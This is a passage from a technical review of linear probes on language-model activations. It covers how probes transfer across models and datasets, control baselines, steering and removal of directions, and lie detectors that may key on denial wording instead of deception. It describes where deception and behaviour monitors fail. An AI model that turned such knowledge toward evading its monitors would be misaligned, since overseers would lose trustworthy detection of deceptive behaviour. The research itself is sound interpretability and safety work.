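A probe that ranks replies well on the hardest dataset may not be detecting lies. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by comparing lies and honest denials that used exactly the same sentence. In this comparison, their three main directions, built from honest and deceptive role-play, did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. They also built a direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, both followed by the same denials. This direction separated the identically worded lies and honest denials on two of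 the four models, and narrowly on a third.

### Why a rotated direction can still rank well

Probes sometimes transfer between models even when the network's direction for a property has rotated. Tsatsos applied each XSTest probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base model: a chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. In these models, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35° from the base model's direction. The probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

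Part of the explanation is that a moderate rotation lowers a probe's performance only slightly. If the classes form round clouds with equal spread, rotating the difference between their means by θ leaves a fraction cos θ of the separation along the old direction. A rotation of 30° leaves 87%, which would reduce a probe's separation from s = 2 to 1.73 and its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89.

Probes transferred to the four distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the rotation. This can happen because the class difference can rotate without shrinking along its old direction. Suppose the difference is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.15) in the new one. The angle between them is about 30°, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate finds a gap of 2 in both. Tsatsos considers this kind of change a plausible explanation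 but treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models. Among the chat models, some probes kept more separation than predicted and others kept less.

The angle between two probe directions can mislead for a related reason. In the earlier example with coordinates A and B, the probe with weights (1, 5) is 79° from the probe with weights (1, 0), yet they rank the original data almost identically because B barely varies. A better comparison weights each direction by its variance in the new data:

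cosine_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) √(vᵀMv))

where M is the covariance matrix of the new dataset. For the two example probes, this is almost 1 on the original data, but it falls to 0.27 when the spread along B rises to 1.

Ying and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the new dataset. In eight sets of experiments covering three models, the weighted cosine between the two explained at least 93% of the variation in the transferred probes' AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found the same contrast for truth probes, where the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation and the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

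The ordinary cosine sometimes tracks transfer. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), mean-difference directions for hallucination were nearly perpendicular between datasets, and their cosine correlated at 0.86 with AUROC after transfer, though over only six pairs. The weighted cosine worked less well for mean-difference probes in Ying and colleagues' tests, explaining 79% of the variation. Its main practical limit is that it needs a probe trained on labelled data from the new dataset, and anyone with those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

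### Probes based on anchor examples

A probe can take as input an activation's angles to a fixed set of examples instead of its coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, call these examples anchors. For each input, they joined the activations from every layer into one vector, then computed its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor. With 300 anchors, a linear probe receives 300 numbers, however many coordinates the model has. The same probe can therefore run on a different model once that model has processed the anchors.

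In one test, probes learned to predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it would be correct. They were trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on GSM8K, which contains simpler word problems. Anchored probes had an AUROC of 75.3% on GSM8K, compared with 63.0% for standard probes on a single layer. On trivia questions, anchored probes also transferred better between datasets in every direction tested. For detecting unsafe replies, anchored and standard probes performed about equally (77.9% and 78.3%).

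Anchors did not always make probes portable between models. When Bakker and Louizos applied the MATH probes to GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored 52% to 53%, close to chance. Probes trained on that model scored about 79%, so its activations did contain the information.

The GSM8K result does not establish that uneven norms harmed the standard probe. The anchored probe used angles, which ignore a vector's overall length, but it also used every layer and had far fewer inputs, and either difference could have helped. It was already ahead on MATH itself, by 81.8% to 77.9%. Joining the layers also leaves the unevenness between them in place, because layers with long activations contribute most to the angle.

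### How much of the failure comes from norms

No published study appears to have measured how much of a probe's failure on new data comes from changes in activation length. Shire and Kim found that the spread of scores often changes. Longer activations can widen the spread, but so can greater variation along the probe direction among activations of the same length.

Uneven norms could plausibly affect probes on long prompts. When a probe averages activations over tokens, a first-token activation with a large norm has almost no effect on the average in a 900,000-token prompt, but it does in a short one. A probe with some weight along that activation's direction would therefore score the two prompts differently even if they meant the same thing. Averaging over a long prompt also dilutes the harmful passage, which would cause errors too, and the Gemini results do not separate the two effects.

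The closest evidence suggests that changes in the mean and scale of activations do not fully explain why probes fail on unfamiliar data. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), linear readouts of a model's upcoming answer worked when their training data included every prompt format. On a format left out of training, their correlation with the target fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. Matching the mean and scale of the activations did not restore the correlation and sometimes made it negative.

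*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tests something different, replacing one model's activations with activations translated from another. The translated vectors had a norm of about 0.85, compared with about 69 for the receiving model's own. Correcting their length recovered only a small part of the lost performance. By contrast, Leask and Al Moubayed found that shifts and stretches of the whole activation space partly explained, in some cases, why probes transferred poorly from a base model to a fine-tuned one. They wrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as 10 activations, which makes the probes insensitive to such changes.

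Measuring directly how much length normalisation helps on a new dataset would take three probes: one trained on the original raw activations, one trained on the same activations after normalisation, and one trained on the new dataset to show what is achievable. If their AUROCs on the new dataset were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.90, normalisation would have closed 0.06 of the 0.20 gap, or 30%. The researcher should also report the false-positive rate at the original threshold, because a uniform change in length could make the probe unusable at that threshold without changing the AUROC.

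## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that keeps its AUROC on unfamiliar data shows only that the activations contain something that predicts the label. To call a property decodable, a researcher needs a score above what a classifier could reach without that property. Claiming that the fitted direction is the model's own direction for the property requires evidence that other features, or a few activations with large norms, have not shifted it. To show that the model uses the property, the researcher has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

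### Baselines for decodability

The simplest baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone, for instance on word counts. It measures how well surface wording predicts the labels. One such classifier failed on reversed number statements in much the same way as a truth probe, which revealed a cue that both probably used. If a probe does no better than the text classifier, its score is no evidence that the network computed the property.

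Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's score could be due to chance. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, refits the probe and counts how often a shuffled fit scores at least as well as the real one. If none of 99 shuffled fits does, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.01. Even a probe that relies entirely on text length, position or norm will pass this test, because shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, including links through these shortcuts.

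A third baseline is the same network with random weights. Its activations still depend on which words the input contains, so a probe on them shows how much information is available without training the network. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, transferred five safety probes from one Qwen model to four other trained models and to a randomly initialised one. On the random network, four of the probes had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. The probe for harmful content reached 0.63, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 on the trained networks, so nearly half of its margin over chance did not require a trained network. Probes fitted directly to the random network might have done better.

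#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy came from memorising words. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

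| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as predict real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 vs. 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

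*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested whether control accuracy depends only on the probe, and found that it fell substantially when the same probes ran on a random network. Low selectivity can therefore result from activations that identify words very clearly, as well as from a probe that is too powerful.

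Researchers can design a control for any shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that distinguish hidden states that succeed at a task from those that fail. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which states were labeled successful. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

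The same design would work for activations with uneven norms. A researcher could sort the examples into narrow bands by norm, shuffle the labels within each band and refit the probe. This control probe could still use any link between norm and label, so the gap between its score and the original probe's would measure how much the original probe predicts beyond that link.

#### High accuracy without the concept

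None of these baselines identifies the property that a probe has learned. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how large this problem can be in an image classifier. For each of 148 object types, such as horses, they trained a probe and collected images that it flagged even though the object was absent. They then trained a second probe with only these false positives as its positive examples. Although none of these examples contained the object, the second probes detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original probes.

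The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that the original probes relied heavily on correlated features, such as typical surroundings. Part of that similarity comes from the procedure, which used the first probe to select the second one's training images. The 74% is stronger evidence, because it shows that a probe can reach most of the usual accuracy from things that merely accompany the concept.

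### Why the best classifier points away from the feature

Marks and Tegmark's argument about overlapping features is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a statement's truth t is +1 or −1 and adds t·(1, 0) to a two-coordinate activation. Another feature f, which averages zero and is independent of truth, adds f·(1, 1). The activation is then

x = (t + f, f)

A score along the truth direction (1, 0) equals t + f, so it has the wrong sign whenever f has the opposite sign to t and a larger magnitude. Subtracting the second coordinate, f, from the first leaves exactly t, so the best classifier points along (1, −1), 45° from the truth direction. It gives the two coordinates weights of equal size, although truth affects only the first. The mean difference is (2, 0), which lies along the truth direction.

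Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem earlier in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their equivalent example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In their second example, the two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

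They call the classifier's weights a filter and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the pattern a for a probe with weights w is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

For the truth example, this formula converts (1, −1) back to (1, 0). It assumes that whatever the score leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the score, and it cannot correct a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Researchers who decode brain recordings still use it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the sizes of the converted weights, because choices such as the class labels and the penalty can affect their signs.

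The two directions have an exact relation in a simple case. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ_c, the logistic direction is proportional to

Σ_c⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The tilt away from the mean difference is thus part of the ideal classifier, and collecting more data will not remove it.

#### Which direction to trust

The mean difference is the better estimate of the feature direction if other features are independent of the label, but long examples distort it more. Haufe and colleagues' conversion has the same weakness, because the pattern it gives for a two-class least-squares probe is proportional to the mean difference. In the earlier example with one long negative among 100 activations, the least-squares probe pointed in exactly the right direction, (1, 0), but converting it with the covariance of all 100 activations gives (1, −1), which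 is off by 45°. Researchers who convert a probe should therefore check whether long activations distort the covariance matrix, or compute it without first tokens and other spikes.

The logistic direction is usually the better choice for a detector, but its tilt is a drawback in an intervention. In the two-coordinate example, adding (2, 0) to a false statement changes t from −1 to +1 and leaves f unchanged. Adding (1, −1) makes the same change to t but also lowers f by 1.

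### Adding, swapping and removing a direction

Researchers intervene along a unit direction v in three main ways.

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adding (steering) | x + αv | Whether a push of size α along v changes the output |
| Swapping | x + (v·z − v·x)v | Whether the output follows the value along v taken from another input, z |
| Removing | x − (v·x)v | Whether the output changes when the value along v is zero |

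Uneven norms affect all of these tests. Adding a vector of norm 10 at right angles to an activation of norm 20 turns the activation by 27°, but adding the same vector to an activation of norm 1,000 turns it by only 0.6°, which will have little effect on the next block. Removing a direction v sets each activation's component along v to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If every activation has a component near 500, setting it to zero is an extreme change, and replacing it with the average would be gentler.

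To find which tokens and layers mattered, Marks and Tegmark first swapped whole activations between two prompts, one stating that Chicago is in Canada and the other that Toronto is. Swaps at three groups of positions changed the model's answer: the city name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They then added probe directions at the end of statements about Spanish words and measured how far this moved the model from answering "false" to answering "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones. The table gives the results for shifting false statements towards true.

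| Probe's training data | Llama-2-13B, logistic | Llama-2-13B, mean difference | Llama-2-70B, logistic | Llama-2-70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger-than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in every row, although the methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Its advantage was much smaller on the 70B model. On that model, logistic directions from the city data did slightly better (0.99 and 0.89) when Marks and Tegmark pushed true statements towards false.

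The comparison also confounds the direction of each push with its length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to move the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's score. If a logistic probe's direction lies at an angle φ from the mean difference, its push is cos φ times as long as the mean-difference push. At 60°, it would be half as long, which could explain part of its weaker effect.

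Successful steering doesn't show that a direction represents the property it is named after. The probes in the last row learned to separate likely from unlikely text and were poor truth classifiers on several datasets, but steering with their mean difference still changed the model's verdicts. This may be because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements.

### When removal leaves the information in place

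A common way to test whether a model uses the property a probe reads is to remove the probe direction and see whether the model gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that this test assumes the removal has made the property unavailable. To check, Jiang fitted a new probe to the activations after the removal. In 58 of 60 training runs of small networks, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original's.

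A network can store a property more than once. Suppose an activation is (y, y) and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The model's performance may drop if its later layers read the first coordinate, but not if they read the second. The property is still available in both cases, so the effect on performance does not show whether the model needs it.

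Jiang's networks tracked a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far was odd (parity), the product of a series of permutations, or the current depth of nested brackets. To erase the state more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly fitted a linear probe and removed its direction until a probe performed no better than chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions. The losses below are shares of the model's margin over chance.

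| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | Up to 100 of 128 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Permutations, small transformer | Up to 100 of 128 | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | Up to 256 of 768 | 71% | 2% |
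| Parity, Mamba-130M | Up to 256 of 768 | 89% | 1% |

Jiang reports that removing a single direction had lowered performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%, which would have suggested that the models did not use the state. However, an appendix gives larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% and 32%, so the size of the original effect is uncertain. The bracket results show why the random control is needed, since removing 100 of 128 directions greatly harms performance whichever directions are removed. This control matches only the number of directions, and the probe directions may also carry other information the model needs.

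In one run of a small Mamba network on parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's score to 0.514, about chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have held the state in a form that no linear probe could read, or recovered it elsewhere. In the larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within the limit, so the erasure was incomplete in the other 12.

#### One direction can be enough

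So many directions are needed partly because the probes are logistic. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if the class averages are equal, the best linear predictor under a convex loss gives every activation the same score. For two classes, removing the mean-difference direction makes the averages equal, so this single removal prevents logistic and least-squares probes from recovering the label on those data.

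In the earlier example with x = (t + f, f), removing the classifier direction (1, −1) leaves both coordinates equal to f + t/2. If f is normally distributed with variance one, a new probe would still have an AUROC of 0.76. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, f), which contains nothing about truth, but it also deletes part of f. A more precise option is to read the value with the classifier w and subtract it along the mean difference δ:

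x − (w·x) δ / (w·δ)

In the example, this gives (f, f), which removes truth and leaves the other feature intact. Jiang did not test mean-difference removal, and a group of spikes could rotate δ so far that the removal would disturb many unrelated things. Fitting a new probe afterwards shows whether either version worked on held-out data.

Jiang describes two further errors that can make a removal look harmless. The first is converting a probe from standardised to original units, which can produce a direction along which activations barely vary. For pretrained Mamba on parity, activations varied about as much along the probe direction as along a random one, so removing it changed almost nothing. Jiang treats a single-direction result as uninterpretable if the variance along that direction is less than three times the variance along random directions. The second error is fitting the probe on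 one vector and intervening on another. In Pythia, standard software returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation, but an intervention on the last block changes them before it.

### Directions that detect without controlling

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a truth probe matter to the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively as it judged factual statements, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. The top 100 features in the two rankings shared only 12, though chance would give fewer than one.

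Removing features shared by both rankings flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number of features found only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the features found only in the probe's ranking had a larger effect on the probe's score (a relative change of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features).

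The shared features had an advantage because they were selected partly for their effect on the output. On statements held out from the ranking, the difference was also smaller, with 12% for shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. More clearly, alignment with the probe's weights is a poor guide on its own, because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both alignment and activity, removing 16 of them flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for alignment alone.

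Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that contributed only to the probe score lowered that score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token in any prompt. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of prompts.

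These results do not show that the model never uses its information about toxicity. When a report quotes a toxic message, the appropriate next word may be the same whether or not the model detects the toxicity. The toxicity might matter only later, for example in whether the model continues. A test of whether the model uses a property is informative only if the measured output should depend on that property.

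#### Detection, steering and removal compared

A 2026 experiment on four model families tested how well directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) detect the behaviour, steer it, and affect it when removed. Nearly every direction detected the behaviour well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Every direction also steered it, with larger pushes producing larger changes, but removing the directions gave mixed results.

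| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced the behaviour | Reduced the behaviour |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 percentage points | Reduced the behaviour |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced the behaviour | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed (AUROC of 0.49) | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

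The proposed explanation is that the mean difference sometimes mixes the behaviour with a correlated feature, such as formality or prompt length. Removing the direction of greatest within-class variation before computing the mean difference changed the Gemma-2 result from a 3-point rise to a 17-point fall. In Mistral, the corrected direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the original. A high similarity would suggest that the plain mean difference is safe to use, but the proposed cutoff of 0.80 came from the same experiments it was meant to classify.

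The Gemma-2 failure is consistent with the erasure theorem, which covers only linear predictors at one layer, on data with the same class averages. The model can process information nonlinearly, later layers can recover it from other tokens, and new prompts may combine the behaviour and the correlated feature differently.

### When interventions mislead

The main objection to all these tests is that they can push activations to values that never occur in normal use. A model's response to such values may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily works. Steering is the obvious example, because there are many directions along which a large enough push will change the output in some way.

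Swapping has the same weakness, even though the new value comes from a real input. Jiang describes a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a swap can change the output as if a feature had changed, while working through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks a property but doesn't affect later layers. The second coordinate is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. If the chosen direction is (1, 1), giving the activation (−1, 0) the value that (1, 0) has along that direction turns it into (0, 1). The new value along the direction is normal, but the second coordinate is now 1 instead of 0, which changes the output.

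One reply is to show that the intervention was small. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's norm on average, the model always answered "True" or "False", and its next-token probabilities changed little overall. This is useful evidence, but when a few coordinates dominate the norm, a small share of it can still be a large change along the removed direction. Suppose activations have a norm of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 2 along that direction. A change of 5.7% of the norm is then 57, or 28.5 standard deviations. Reporting the change in standard deviations along the direction avoids this problem.

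Another reply is to compare the effect with that of removing other directions of similar variance. When Jiang removed random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe direction, the models lost at most 0.4% of their margin over chance. The amount of variance deleted therefore does not fully explain the damage from removing the probe direction. This control would not reveal a dormant pathway, because random directions are unlikely to point along it.

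The most convincing evidence is an intervention whose effect the researcher could predict. Many things can damage a model, but few would make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false on a topic the probe wasn't trained on, as Marks and Tegmark's directions did. To rule out dormant pathways, the researcher can also check whether the altered activations resemble real ones in every direction that later layers respond to. That is much harder than checking one direction, so an intervention usually makes it more plausible that the model uses what the probe reads, but doesn't prove it.

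### Should the result depend on the coordinates?

Two models can give identical outputs on every input and still have different activations. Lee and Kondor argue that a claim about what such models represent should therefore not depend on which model's activations a probe receives.

At the last layer, they prove how the numbers can differ. Let h and h′ be the two models' final activations, and let L and L′ be the matrices that turn them into output scores, so that Lh = L′h′ for every input. If the activations span the whole space and both matrices have full rank, there is exactly one invertible matrix A with

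h′ = Ah

If the output layer has its own constants, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift. Any linear probe on the first model, with weights w, then has an exact counterpart on the second, with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw, that gives every input the same score. Lee and Kondor also prove that the only probe families with this property and a limited number of free parameters are polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the simplest useful case, followed by quadratic probes, which can detect distance from a centre.

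Even when a counterpart exists, a fitting method may not find it if the method uses lengths or angles, which A can change.

| Method | Same predictions after an invertible change of coordinates? |
|---|---|
| Least squares with a unique solution | Yes |
| Unpenalised logistic regression with a finite solution | Yes |
| Mean difference corrected by the inverse covariance matrix | Yes |
| Plain mean difference | No |
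| Ridge or penalised logistic regression | No |
| Any linear fit after length normalisation | No |
| Standardisation followed by a ridge penalty | Only if A rescales single coordinates |

This list is inferred from the formulas, and it seems to be a reason to prefer unpenalised probes only if considered alone. In the birth-year experiment, the ridge direction affected the model far more than the least-squares direction did, even though the ridge direction depends on the coordinates. Giving the same predictions in all coordinates does not help a method separate signal from noise in a limited sample.

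We also have good reason to treat the coordinates inside a network as less arbitrary than those at its output. Lee and Kondor's exact result applies only to the final readout, and they note that middle layers may have different symmetries. In a Llama-style model, each block divides its input by the input's Euclidean length. Rotating the whole residual stream preserves these lengths, so matching changes to the weights can keep the model's behaviour the same. Stretching the stream along one direction changes the ratios between lengths, and adjusting the weights generally cannot undo this. Probes that use a ridge penalty, a plain mean difference or length normalisation give the same predictions after a rotation, and they depend on the same measure of length as the network.

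Standardisation is harder to defend on these grounds because it rescales each coordinate separately, so it can give different results after a rotation. It may still help with fitting. If a property can be decoded only with one penalty or one scaling, the researcher should report that. Failure to decode a property under a heavy penalty is only weak evidence that the information is absent.
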